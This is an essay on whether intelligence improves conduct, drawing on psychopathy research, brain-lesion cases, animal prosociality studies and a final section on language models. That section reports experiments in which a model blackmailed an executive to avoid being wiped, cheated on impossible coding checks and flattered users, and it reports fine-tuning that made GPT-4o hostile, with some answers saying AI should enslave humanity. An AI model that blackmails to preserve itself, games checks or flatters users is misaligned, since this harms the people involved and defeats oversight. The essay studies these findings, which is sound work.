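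Even a small interaction can reverse the link between intelligence and antisocial behaviour in very callous people. Suppose, as an invented example, that each extra standard deviation of intelligence goes with 0.10 of a standard deviation less antisocial behaviour in people of average callousness, a slope of −0.10, and that this slope rises by 0.10 with each standard deviation of callousness. The slope is then zero in people one standard deviation above average in callousness. In people three standard deviations above average it is +0.20, so higher intelligence goes with more antisocial behaviour. If the two traits are independent and normally distributed, the interaction explains only 1% of the variance in antisocial behaviour, because so few people are callous enough for it to matter much.

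A student sample is a poor place to look for such people. Watts and colleagues' students varied less in coldheartedness than a community sample of 160 adults did, and less in most other psychopathic traits than offenders did. When the researchers applied a standard correction for this, the correlations between psychopathy and intelligence hardly changed. They did not report a similar correction for the interactions, and no correction can replace data from the callous people missing from the sample.

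The prisoners studied by González Moraga and colleagues varied more, and psychologists had interviewed each of them instead of relying on a questionnaire. They rated eleven kinds of aggressive and antisocial behaviour by how often each had occurred, giving a total score of up to 55. Men with higher scores on the affective facet had worse histories of this behaviour, but the interaction between that facet and intelligence was almost zero (a standardised coefficient of −0.003). Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that intelligence has a different effect in people without guilt or empathy.

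However, the estimate is less precise than it looks. For a prisoner with an average affective score, 15 extra IQ points went with about 1.6 more points of aggressive behaviour, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if that figure is exactly right, the 95% interval for the interaction means that, for a prisoner with the highest possible affective score, the same 15 IQ points could go with anything from about 2 points less aggressive behaviour to 5 points more. So the study is compatible with intelligence making the most callous men either a little less aggressive or noticeably more aggressive.

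Intelligence interacted significantly only with the interpersonal facet. Charming and manipulative prisoners had more aggressive histories than others if their intelligence was about average, and less aggressive ones if it was lower. But most of the prisoners scored zero on this facet, a few unusual men influenced the result, and the model explained only 2.9% of the differences in aggression. The scale also mainly records outbursts and fights, so it would barely register fraud, which might be how a clever, callous man does most of his harm.

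Together these studies show neither that intelligence restrains callous people nor that it makes them more harmful. The Spanish game experiment also found no clear interaction, but it was too small to settle the matter. The null results are consistent with the slope for intelligence staying the same as empathy weakens, but nobody has tested this well among the people for whom it matters most.

### Misconduct and getting caught

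Smarter people may simply get caught less, as some LessWrong users suggested. Researchers who count convictions can therefore confuse good behaviour with successful crime.

Etzler and colleagues tried to separate conduct from its legal consequences. Participants filled in questionnaires about their psychopathic traits, antisocial acts and crimes, and took a verbal intelligence test. Those with stronger psychopathic traits had committed more antisocial acts, and those with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to have escaped detection. On this evidence, an intelligent psychopathic person may have a clean record without having treated people any better than a less intelligent one did.

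More than half of the participants were in prison, though, and prisoners tend to have lower verbal scores than other people. The intelligent participants outside prison may have escaped conviction for reasons other than good planning, such as better lawyers or more sympathetic police. People may also lie on questionnaires about what they have done, and those with the most to hide may be the most skilled at lying.

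In the 1970s, Widom recruited psychopathic people through newspaper advertisements, according to Etzler and colleagues. Of these people, 64% had been arrested but only 18% had been convicted, which suggests how large the gap between conduct and criminal convictions can be. Researchers who looked for psychopathic people only in prisons would have missed most of this group.

The difference between committing crimes and getting caught may also help explain some of the conflicting results. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* followed 254 boys for five years and found that those with lower IQs were rearrested sooner for serious crimes. Hampton and colleagues asked teenagers about their own offenses, and the brightest of the very psychopathic ones reported the most. Both results could be true if bright offenders commit more crimes but get caught for fewer of them, though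 the two studies also differ in other ways. Watts and colleagues likewise suggest that intelligent, fearless students may have had less trouble with the law because they were better at avoiding getting caught.

Even if intelligence makes callous people commit fewer crimes, the reason could be that they fear punishment. All the people in these studies live among police, courts, employers and relatives who can punish them. The results are therefore little evidence of how callous people would use their intelligence if nobody could punish them.

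### When brain damage weakens the motives

Neurologists sometimes see patients whose social motives have weakened but whose intelligence has not. Many of these patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, low and near the middle.

*Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews several decades of these cases. One of the best known is EVR, who was prudent and responsible until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. The operation left him with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. He then became too unreliable to keep his job, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, lost his marriage of many years, and eventually moved in with his parents. Yet he did as well as other people or better on nearly every standard test of intelligence, language and attention.

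Later studies compared groups of patients with ventromedial damage to healthy people and to patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. Those with ventromedial damage shared less money with strangers in the dictator game, and in another game they were less likely to repay money a stranger had entrusted to them. Vietnam War veterans with injuries in this region reported much less guilt and sadness than other veterans.

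However, the damage does not completely remove empathy and guilt. Some studies found that patients still caught other people's emotions normally but were less inclined to see things from their point of view. Patients also tend to be more irritable and easily frustrated. In one experiment, a patient told a stranger he had felt guilty for cheating on his wife. The researchers treated this as oversharing, but it also suggests that he knew what guilt was.

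Patients injured in adulthood usually remember moral rules and social conventions, and can solve social problems that a tester describes to them, but some of their moral judgements change. *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010) found that nine such patients were more lenient than other people towards someone who tried to harm another person and failed. For example, if a man put sugar in his wife's tea believing it was poison, the patients would tend to give more weight to her survival than other people would.

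In these cases, a patient's intelligence stays about the same while some of his motives weaken, which is the reverse of the usual comparison. In terms of the earlier model, this helps to show how conduct changes with the motives at a given level of intelligence, but not how it changes with intelligence in people who lack those motives. EVR lost his marriage and his job despite his high intelligence scores, but he might have done even worse with low ones.

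People whose social motives were damaged in early childhood, before they could learn much from these feelings, come closest to having a mind without them. In 1999, neurologists in Iowa reported on two adults with such early injuries. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family and from other children, lied constantly, attacked people, and had no friends. She had a baby at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. She never expressed guilt or remorse, and the neurologists saw little or no sign of empathy.

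The other patient was a 23-year-old man. Surgeons had removed a brain tumour when he was three months old. He did better as a child and finished high school, but then ran up large debts, stole carelessly, and threatened and sometimes assaulted people. He fathered a child and did nothing to support it. Like the woman, he showed no guilt.

Both patients had ordinary intelligence. On six parts of a standard IQ test, all their scores fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles, or IQs of roughly 90 to 110. The woman's teachers thought she was intelligent and capable. Upbringing does not easily explain the patients' problems either, since both had stable homes, educated parents, and siblings who behaved normally.

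Schneider and Koenigs describe a similar case from the 1940s. JP, a boy whose frontal lobes were damaged from birth, had average intelligence but lied incessantly, stole cars, got into fights and was expelled from school. These are only a few cases, and doctors are more likely to write about patients who get into serious trouble. But the cases show that ordinary intelligence and a good home are sometimes not enough for decent conduct.

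Patients injured as adults are usually less dangerous to others. The Iowa neurologists studied more than 25 such patients and found that they generally did not steal or commit violence, and most often harmed themselves. One explanation is that they had spent decades learning how to treat people while they still had normal feelings. A child who snatches a toy and sees another child cry may learn to feel bad about snatching, and the habit of not snatching may survive even if the feeling later fades.

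Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues tested this idea in 2014. They asked people to judge 50 imaginary situations, some of which involved a selfish act, such as lying on a CV or harming an annoying boss, that would break a simple moral rule. According to *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer* (Ulu, 2014), they compared eight people whose damage to this region occurred by the age of 16 with nine who had early damage elsewhere, six whose damage to the region occurred in adulthood, and 12 healthy people.

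The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports that the patients injured early in life approved of selfish acts more often than any other group. Those injured before age five approved most often. Patients injured as adults rarely approved, much like healthy people. Taber-Thomas and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier study of prisoners and found that psychopathic prisoners approved of selfish acts more often than other prisoners did.

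The early-injury patients still seemed to care somewhat about other people's welfare. They usually approved of mildly wrong acts that would help others, such as telling a lie to save people from physical harm. Taber-Thomas and colleagues concluded that the patients cared about others but gave them too little weight relative to themselves. But approving of an imaginary lie requires no sacrifice, so the patients may have learned that helping people is the approved answer. If they did care, even these unusual patients had weakened social motives rather than none.

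Neither kind of patient closely resembles a mind that fully understands morality but has never cared about it. Patients injured as adults understand most moral rules, but they cared about morality before their injuries. The two patients injured as babies had little guilt or empathy, but they also understood morality poorly. When the neurologists asked them about moral dilemmas, the patients thought mainly about avoiding punishment, as a child of about ten might. Some psychopathic offenders may be a closer match, because they can explain moral rules well but feel little for their victims.

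Damage to this region also impairs planning, which makes the patients' conduct harder to interpret. In a well-known gambling experiment, players choose between packs of cards. Some packs pay well at first but lose money over time, while others pay less but make money overall. Healthy players gradually move to the better packs, but patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad ones. The two Iowa patients did the same, and they also did poorly on a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead.

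The woman who shoplifted repeatedly may have felt no guilt, failed to think about the police, or both. The Iowa neurologists noticed that both patients' lies were almost childishly transparent and that their aggression was impulsive, unlike that of a typical psychopath. A person with equally little guilt who planned well might have stayed out of trouble, or done much more harm undetected. Standard intelligence tests measure reasoning and knowledge better than this kind of foresight, so the patients' normal scores do not show which would have happened if they had planned well.

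## Do more intelligent species show more concern for others?

Researchers have not yet found a person who clearly lacks all four social motives, but other species vary much more widely in their social motives. Among common marmosets, small South American monkeys, the whole group helps to feed the young. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes how an adult with food will often hold it out, call the infants and wait for one to take it. Most octopuses, by contrast, live alone.

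Comparing species lets researchers vary social motives, which are nearly constant in human studies. They can check whether concern for others tends to accompany intelligence, and whether equally intelligent animals can treat each other very differently. Intelligence here has the broader meaning of skill at reaching goals, because other species cannot take human intelligence tests such as the Swedish army's.

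### Which primates give food away?

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, measured how readily primates help others without being asked. They put a board with a food bowl outside each group's enclosure. An animal could pull a handle to bring the bowl within reach of its companions, but it could not reach the food from there. To feed the others, it had to leave the spot nearest the food and keep holding the handle while they ate, because the board slid back when it let go.

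The animals first practised with food they could reach. Each group then had five sessions with food in the distant bowl and five control sessions with the bowl empty. Some animals might enjoy pulling handles, so the researchers counted only those that pulled significantly more often when there was food to give. If a group kept giving, the researchers also blocked the bowl with mesh to see whether the animals would pull less once pulling fed nobody. A group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two food sessions in which a companion got the food.

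The sample covered 24 groups from 15 species: two lemurs, nine monkeys, two gibbons, chimpanzees and humans. The humans were three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich, who took the test without a teacher in the room. Lion tamarins, relatives of the marmosets, gave food in 98.6% of trials in their last session, while lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs gave none in their last two.

The best predictor of a species' score was how much animals other than the mother care for infants. Brain size, the researchers' stand-in for cognitive ability, was a much weaker predictor. Among the non-human species, it scored 19.9 points worse than shared infant care on the researchers' measure of fit, and statisticians usually treat a gap of more than ten as strong evidence against the worse explanation. Larger-brained species gave slightly less, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted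 for infant care. The children gave about as much as the pattern in other primates would predict.

The negative link with brain size deserves little weight because a single family of small-brained, generous monkeys could produce all of it. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* points out that marmosets and tamarins are the only primates besides humans that breed cooperatively, and that they have relatively small brains. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that larger-brained primates are generally more giving.

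Burkart and colleagues also checked whether the effect of brain size depended on the amount of shared care. The idea they tested is close to the second premise of the four-step argument, with shared care in place of the social motives. They found no significant interaction, but 14 non-human species are too few to rule one out.

Humans are the most intelligent primates and are exceptionally helpful, but they also share the care of their children. The human case alone therefore cannot show whether intelligence or shared child care explains their concern for others. In *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution*, Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik propose that human ancestors already had minds like those of other apes when shared child care made them more prosocial. If they are right, ape-level intelligence was not enough by itself to produce human levels of concern for others.

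The primate study has two main weaknesses. It tested only one group for 11 of its 15 species, as *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) notes, and groups of the same species can differ. *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance* (Burkart, 2015) found that marmoset groups with more female helpers gave less food. The second weakness is that the three most relevant monkey species belong to one family. If that family evolved shared care and generosity only once, the three species amount to one piece of evidence. Burkart and colleagues adjusted for how closely the species are related, but this cannot create independent cases.

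### Crows and parrots

Birds provide more cases, since roughly 15% to 25% of bird species breed cooperatively, compared with about 3% of mammals, according to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*. The crow family is especially useful because its members have neuron counts similar to those of many primates and solve similarly complex problems.

Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues adapted the food test for eight corvid species in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (2020). When a bird landed on a perch, a seesaw tilted and rolled food to where only another bird could eat it. Brucks, Dam and colleagues used the same device with four parrot species in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality* (2025).

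| Species | Breeds cooperatively? | Food given to others |
|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | 98% and 64% (two groups) |
| Carrion crow | Yes | 57% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | 70% and 0% (two groups) |
| Jackdaw | No | 33% |
| Raven | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | 16% |
| Rook | No | 2% |
| Siberian jay | No | 0% (both groups) |
| Eclectus parrot | Yes | 98% |
| Blue-headed macaw | No | 94% |
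| Galah | No | 78% |
| African grey parrot | No | 25% |

The figures for the crow family count only food delivered by birds that landed more often when another bird could benefit, while those for parrots count all deliveries, so the parrots may look more generous than they are.

In the crow family, species that breed cooperatively gave more, which agrees with the primate results. Males from species that nest in colonies also helped more than other males. Horn and colleagues see no reason to think that the less generous species are less intelligent. Young ravens, for instance, can work together when both get a reward, but in several earlier experiments they showed no sign of helping a partner when they gained nothing themselves.

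These results are fragile, however. Only two of the eight species breed cooperatively, and when the researchers left out the jackdaws, a model with no predictors was among the best. Some scores also depend on few birds. One juvenile provided 95% of the food in the generous group of New Caledonian crows, and the other group had only two members. Only three of the 12 rooks got used to the apparatus, so their score of 2% may reflect nervousness more than indifference.

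The parrots show how intelligence can distort such a test. The birds could feed themselves in every sixth trial. Two eclectus parrots and two galahs discovered that stepping on the perch ended some of the control trials early and brought their own food sooner, so they kept stepping on it. Excluding these birds lowers the share of all trials in which eclectus parrots fed a companion from 99% to 49%. The four may have fed others partly because they were trying to feed themselves.

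Parrots also behave differently in different tests. In an earlier experiment with tokens, African greys had helped their partners and blue-headed macaws had not. In the seesaw test, the macaws gave far more food than the greys did. Brucks and colleagues suggest that a few African greys may have kept the others away from the food. A low score can therefore mean that an animal does not want to help, that it has not understood the task, or that some animals are keeping others away from the food.

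### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos look like an ideal pair for this question because they have similar cognitive abilities but, by reputation, very different characters. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) found in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* that bonobos did better on social problems, such as those requiring an understanding of other minds, and chimpanzees did better on problems involving tools and physical causes. Neither species was clearly more intelligent overall.

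People usually see bonobos as gentle and chimpanzees as violent. *The founder sociality hypothesis* reports that chimpanzees sometimes kill members of their own group, while nobody has seen a wild bonobo kill another bonobo. In an experiment in *Bonobos respond prosocially toward members of other groups*, a bonobo could release a piece of apple for a stranger by leaving a favourite toy, climbing two metres and hanging by one arm to pull out a pin. Bonobos helped although they could never reach the apple themselves. Captive chimpanzees tend to be very hostile to strangers in a neighbouring enclosure.

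Recent studies have found less difference between chimpanzees and bonobos in everyday behaviour. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, recorded 3,243 aggressive acts in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, while in bonobos the sexes were about equally aggressive and males were the more common targets. In one study of wild apes, male bonobos were about three times as aggressive as male chimpanzees, but in another, male chimpanzees were more often physically aggressive. Zoo groups cannot fight their neighbours and killings are rare, so bonobos may still be less prone to the most serious violence.

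Bonobos and chimpanzees also seem equally ready to comfort companions in distress. Brooker, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Within-species variation eclipses between-species differences in Pan consolation*, compared how often apes at two African sanctuaries comforted distressed companions, for example by embracing or touching them. The rates were similar in both species and varied more among individuals of the same species than between the two. Older apes of both species offered less comfort. Clay and de Waal (2013), in *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, had already found that young bonobos comforted others more often than adults did, which counts against the idea that comforting requires advanced reasoning.

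In food tests, chimpanzees have sometimes looked more generous than bonobos. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* (Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2022) reports two such tests of 13 bonobos, with no prosocial behaviour in either. *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2021) reports that chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary would press a button that released fruit juice from a fountain five metres away. They pressed it more often when their companions could drink the juice than when it flowed outside the enclosure. After about a third of the presses, the chimpanzee that had pressed the button went to the fountain, perhaps hoping for a drink. But the chimpanzees pressed more often as the experiment went on, even excluding these presses.

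How much juice the chimpanzees gave depended on their group, and the more tolerant groups were generally more generous. Differences in tolerance between groups can last for years. *Group-level variation in co-feeding tolerance between two sanctuary-housed communities of chimpanzees* (van Leeuwen, Van Donink and colleagues, 2021) compared two groups at the same sanctuary and found that the one that had been more tolerant eight years earlier still was, although some of its members had changed. *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees* (van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 groups across the two species and found too much overlap to call either species more tolerant.

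The contrast between the species is therefore weaker evidence than it once seemed, but differences between groups of chimpanzees support a similar conclusion. Neighbouring groups are unlikely to differ much in average intelligence, yet some are considerably more generous than others. How a chimpanzee treats its companions evidently depends a lot on things other than intelligence, even if all chimpanzees have some concern for them.

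### Octopuses

Octopuses come closer to combining complex problem-solving with no social motives. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reports that they use tools, find their way around, learn in many ways and sometimes play, although their lives are short and largely solitary. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, so octopuses evolved these abilities independently.

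Many biologists think that group life helped to make other animals intelligent. Octopuses are mostly solitary, so their intelligence must have evolved for some other reason. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* describes the leading theory that their ancestors' protective shells shrank and moved inside the body, and that living without this protection favoured flexible behaviour. An octopus can use such behaviour to escape predators without having any concern for other octopuses.

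Octopuses are solitary and show little sign of guilt or lasting friendship. A solitary life does not prove that an animal lacks social motives, but this evidence supports the third premise, that some possible minds lack them, at least for minds about as capable as an octopus. Octopuses are much less useful for testing whether intelligence improves conduct, because an animal that lives alone has few chances to treat others well or badly.

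### Ranking animals by intelligence

No agreed scale of intelligence covers all these species. The most comprehensive set of tests for primates has 16 tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found that their results were largely comparable to those of apes, which have larger brains. Brain size is even less useful for comparing primates with crows, whose small brains contain a great many neurons. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* objects to treating other animals' minds as smaller amounts of the human one.

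Some comparisons need only a rough ranking of intelligence. Few researchers would rate marmosets above chimpanzees at solving problems, but marmosets are much more willing to give food without being asked. Such cases make it hard to believe that concern for others rises steadily with intelligence across species.

Comparisons between species don't rule out a threshold effect. No other animal reasons about ethics as humans do. If moral motivation can come from that kind of reasoning, intelligence might make little difference to concern for others in monkeys and crows but a great deal of difference in any mind above the human level. Humans are the only known animals that could show such an effect, but they also have social motives, which could explain their concern for others.

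## Would an artificial mind have these motives, and does more capability improve its conduct?

Octopuses may well lack social motives, but they cannot write software or draft a contract. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do both. They are obvious candidates for capable minds without the motives nearly all humans share, because they did not evolve, grow up in a family or need anybody's good opinion to survive. But they learned most of what they know from human writing, and they may have learned something like those motives from it too.

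### Approval Reward and sympathy

Steven Byrnes treats the brain as a learning system with a built-in reward function, which makes some things feel good (eating when hungry) and others bad (pain). People come to want whatever tends to bring good feelings. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces reward signals in response to other people. One of them, Sympathy Reward, feels good when a friend or someone we admire seems happy, and bad when they seem to suffer. Another, Approval Reward, depends on how they seem to feel about us.

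In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes writes that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. For example, a cook watching his guest take the first mouthful feels good if she smiles and bad if she winces. From many such moments, he learns to want people to like him and what he does. Byrnes traces much behaviour to this signal, including seeking credit, dodging blame, chasing status, following social rules and punishing people who break them.

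Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how a signal like this can teach people to behave well even when nobody is looking. Genes can build a brain that reacts to a large spider in plain view, but they cannot build one that directly detects a spider behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider set off the bad feeling, a person would soon learn to stop it by shutting his eyes. Byrnes suggests that learned associations feed into the reward function itself, so that merely believing a spider is nearby feels bad. Thoughts about people would work the same way. A woman alone at home, tempted to read her flatmate's diary, pictures the flatmate's face and feels bad at once, although nobody will ever know.

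Most artificial reward works differently from Approval Reward, which also responds to what a person is thinking. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever he sees his robot following the rules. The reward depends only on what he sees, so Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want him to notice it following the rules. That gives it no reason to follow them when he isn't looking.

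Byrnes thinks this signal probably fires thousands of times a day in most people, so they find its absence very hard to imagine. One of his examples is a person who saves for three months to buy a car. He argues that the reward for this apparent sacrifice starts immediately, because she is proud of her plan and tells her friends about it, or imagines telling them. If he is right, some of what looks like foresight in people comes from a social motive, and researchers who study only people could easily attribute it to intelligence.

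All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes describes the groups of brain cells in the circuit as hypothesised, and he supports the account largely by showing how much everyday behaviour it would explain. Sympathy Reward corresponds roughly to empathy, and Approval Reward to concern for status, but the account does not cover attachment, because Byrnes attributes love to separate circuits. Guilt also fits less neatly than it first seems to, since a soldier may feel guilty about a killing that everyone he admires applauded. Byrnes could reply that the soldier is imagining somebody else's disapproval, perhaps that of a dead grandmother, but if the theory allows any imagined judge, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

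Even if the signals exist, they do not guarantee good conduct. Because another person's suffering feels bad, Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to help but also a reason to look away. The effect of Approval Reward depends on whose approval a person imagines. One reader of Byrnes's essay reported replacing their imagined judge with a fictional character of their own choosing. The reader said they had once been unhealthily selfless, but now felt proud of doing things for their own benefit and were hardly affected by the deaths of people they loved.

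### Three ways to build a capable mind

Byrnes thinks that whether an AI system would have anything like Approval Reward depends on how people build it. Language models learn largely by imitating humans, so they behave to some extent as people with Approval Reward do. They apologise, defer to the user's wishes and refuse to help with cruelty. Optimists find this reassuring, but pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable and will break down as the models become more powerful.

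Byrnes takes no side in that dispute because he does not expect language models to match human intelligence in general. He thinks imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. AI systems have since proved major open conjectures in mathematics. This is some evidence against such a limit, though much of their training now goes beyond imitation.

He is more confident about agents that learn by reinforcement, through trial and error with rewards that programmers choose. Such an agent will have no Approval Reward unless someone writes it into the reward function. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and it might not work in a machine that doesn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people. He gives AlphaZero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, as an example of a system that single-mindedly pursues its goal. He expects the most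 powerful future systems to be more like AlphaZero than like chatbots.

His remaining case is the idealised utility maximiser, an imaginary agent that scores every possible future and takes the action with the best expected score. Byrnes doubts that Approval Reward could fit into this framework. If such an agent wants something, it also wants to go on wanting it, because wanting a thing is a good way to get it. But people often wish they didn't want something, as a smoker may with cigarettes, and Byrnes thinks such wishes come mostly from what would impress our friends and the people we admire.

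Actual systems fall between the imitator and the reinforcement learner. Developers first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement to reward answers that people like or, in mathematics and programming, answers that are correct. The first stage could give a model something like human motives, and the second could strengthen, distort or erode them.

### What models pick up from human writing

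A model can acquire the outward signs of a motive without anyone intending it. During pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. A guilty character is likely to apologise, over-explain or confess, so a model that can recognise guilt will better predict what comes next. In post-training, developers teach the model to play the part of a helpful assistant. They cannot tell it what to do in every situation, so in the others it relies on what it has learned about people.

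In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for traces of this inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity on the stories. They then averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted what the emotions had in common, which left a characteristic pattern, or vector, for each one. Activity along these vectors depended on meaning as well as wording. For instance, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the activity changed with the dose, although the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

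The vectors also affected the model's behavior. Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector to its internal activity, or subtracting one, as it runs. In one test, the model read emails in a simulated company and learned that an executive who was having an affair was about to wipe it. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. In another test, the model had to write programs to pass checks that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers strongly subtracted the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they strongly added it.

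Some of the other results resemble findings about people. Weakening the "nervous" vector led to more blackmail, and the model's written reasoning then contained few of its usual moral reservations. Strengthening the "loving" vector made the model more likely to flatter users and give in to them. In one test prompt, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. The model ordinarily suggested, politely, that this was coincidence and explained how to test the idea, but with the "loving" vector strengthened, it encouraged the belief. So even if a model inherits something like affection, that may not make it treat people better.

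Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model probably inherited these representations largely from pretraining. The vectors behaved in broadly similar ways before and after post-training, and they responded to anybody's emotions, including those of users and fictional characters. Post-training left the model's ranking of possible activities much the same overall, but it moved harmful and unsafe activities down. Some of the model's good conduct therefore seems to come from deliberate training and not from what it inherited.

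### Is it only an act?

The same "guilty" vector responds to everybody's guilt, which is a reason for caution. When a user confesses that he forgot his mother's birthday, the vector responds to his guilt, and this may show only that the model recognises guilt in other people.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that Claude has learned concepts of emotions but does not have emotions, even in a purely functional sense. Their objection is that emotions temporarily reorganise how a mind works, not that Claude lacks a body or conscious feelings. Fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions about threats, and guilt moves people to repair the damage. In Claude, they argue, every processing step has the same fixed structure, and an emotion vector changes the output just as any other feature of the context would. They add that brain scans show no consistent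 signature for each human emotion, so a uniform "fear" vector looks more like the meaning of a word than a state of fear.

A fixed structure does not rule out all lasting effects. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state in the model's activity, but they point out that the model can look back at its earlier activity in the same conversation. A model that represented itself as guilty early in a conversation could still act on that later. The effect would normally end with the conversation, while a person can feel guilty for decades.

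Steering experiments cannot settle the dispute by themselves. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) observes that strengthening a concept a model uses to predict text will change the text whether or not the model has an emotional life. It proposes looking for internal structure that tracks the model's own history and circumstances, beyond what human ideas about emotion would explain. For example, researchers could test whether a model that has misled a user becomes more careful with that user than a model that has only read about someone else misleading a user.

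For the four-step argument, whether models feel guilt matters less than whether something restrains them as guilt restrains people, even when nobody is watching and they would gain by doing wrong. The 22% blackmail rate suggests that whatever restrains Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes fails under pressure. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, an earlier study by Lynch and colleagues found that models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail in similar situations. But many people would also blackmail someone who was about to kill them. The model may have resorted to blackmail because it had learned from human stories how desperate people act. If so, the experiment does not show what a mind without human motives would do.

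### Did intelligence and values evolve together?

Francis Heylighen also disputes the idea that a powerful intellect could have arbitrary goals. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), he argues that knowledge and values evolved together and that no real intelligence could work if the two were kept apart. For example, an animal spits out food that tastes bitter. The taste is both a judgement that the food is bad and a prediction that it would make the animal ill. Evolution kept adding such mechanisms, eventually including human feelings, beliefs and social norms.

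Heylighen thinks any intelligent system needs some values because it could not otherwise decide what to think about. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. That is far too many to examine, and the real world offers many more options than a chessboard. Animals manage because their values direct their attention to what matters. He thinks language models manage because they have absorbed human values from text along with human knowledge. He argues that a model asked to plan a paperclip factory would never suggest using human bodies as raw material, because that would not be a plausible continuation of the plan. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

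Heylighen's paper partly supports the premise that AI systems lack the social motives. He writes that language models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values, because they do not have to keep themselves alive and natural selection never shaped them. He says they have no drive for survival or dominance and feel nothing. On his account, a model that comforts a grieving user has learned how caring people write but has no empathy.

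But Heylighen rejects the usual worry about this premise. If a model learns decent values as part of learning to be useful, it may not need empathy or guilt to treat people well. This would fill the gap in the human evidence for only one kind of AI system, and Heylighen doesn't claim that it applies to every possible mind. He warns that AI agents that could copy themselves and compete for resources might evolve values that conflict with human ones.

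Heylighen's argument that intelligence requires values is stronger than his argument that the values will be good. A thief also needs to know what to pay attention to, such as unlocked windows. AlphaZero copes with the immense number of possible Go games because it has learned which positions tend to lead to a win, and it makes that judgement without considering anyone's welfare. Heylighen could answer that Go is a closed world with fixed rules, but the example still shows that a system can focus on what is relevant without adopting human morals.

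Heylighen also describes human writing as more benign than it is. Crime novels and court reports are full of plans for murder, theft and embezzlement, which he thinks training texts are highly unlikely to include. A model that has absorbed the values in human text has therefore also absorbed those of its villains. He accepts that models need further safeguards, and mentions blackmail as something developers should train them to avoid.

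His one piece of evidence that capability helps comes from studies in which models that reason better also do better on moral dilemmas. These studies concern what Myers and Everett call moral competence. A model can answer very well when asked whether blackmail is wrong and still blackmail an executive who threatens to wipe it.

### A little bad training can spoil a lot

A small amount of extra training on a narrow task can substantially change a capable model's character, which we would not expect if good conduct came with capability. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and trained it further on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or the treatment of humans. Afterwards, the model gave harmful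 or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, and some of these answers said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to the same questions.

For comparison, the researchers trained the model on similar code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure examples for a legitimate purpose such as a class on computer security. This training did not make the model hostile, so the insecure code alone was not responsible for the hostility. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered, as it would to a person judging a programmer's character.

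Six thousand examples changed GPT-4o's conduct a great deal, but they can hardly have changed its general capability much, because they are very few compared with what it had already learned. This is good evidence that capability does not keep a model's values stable. It also fits the pessimists' description of the models' good behaviour as brittle.

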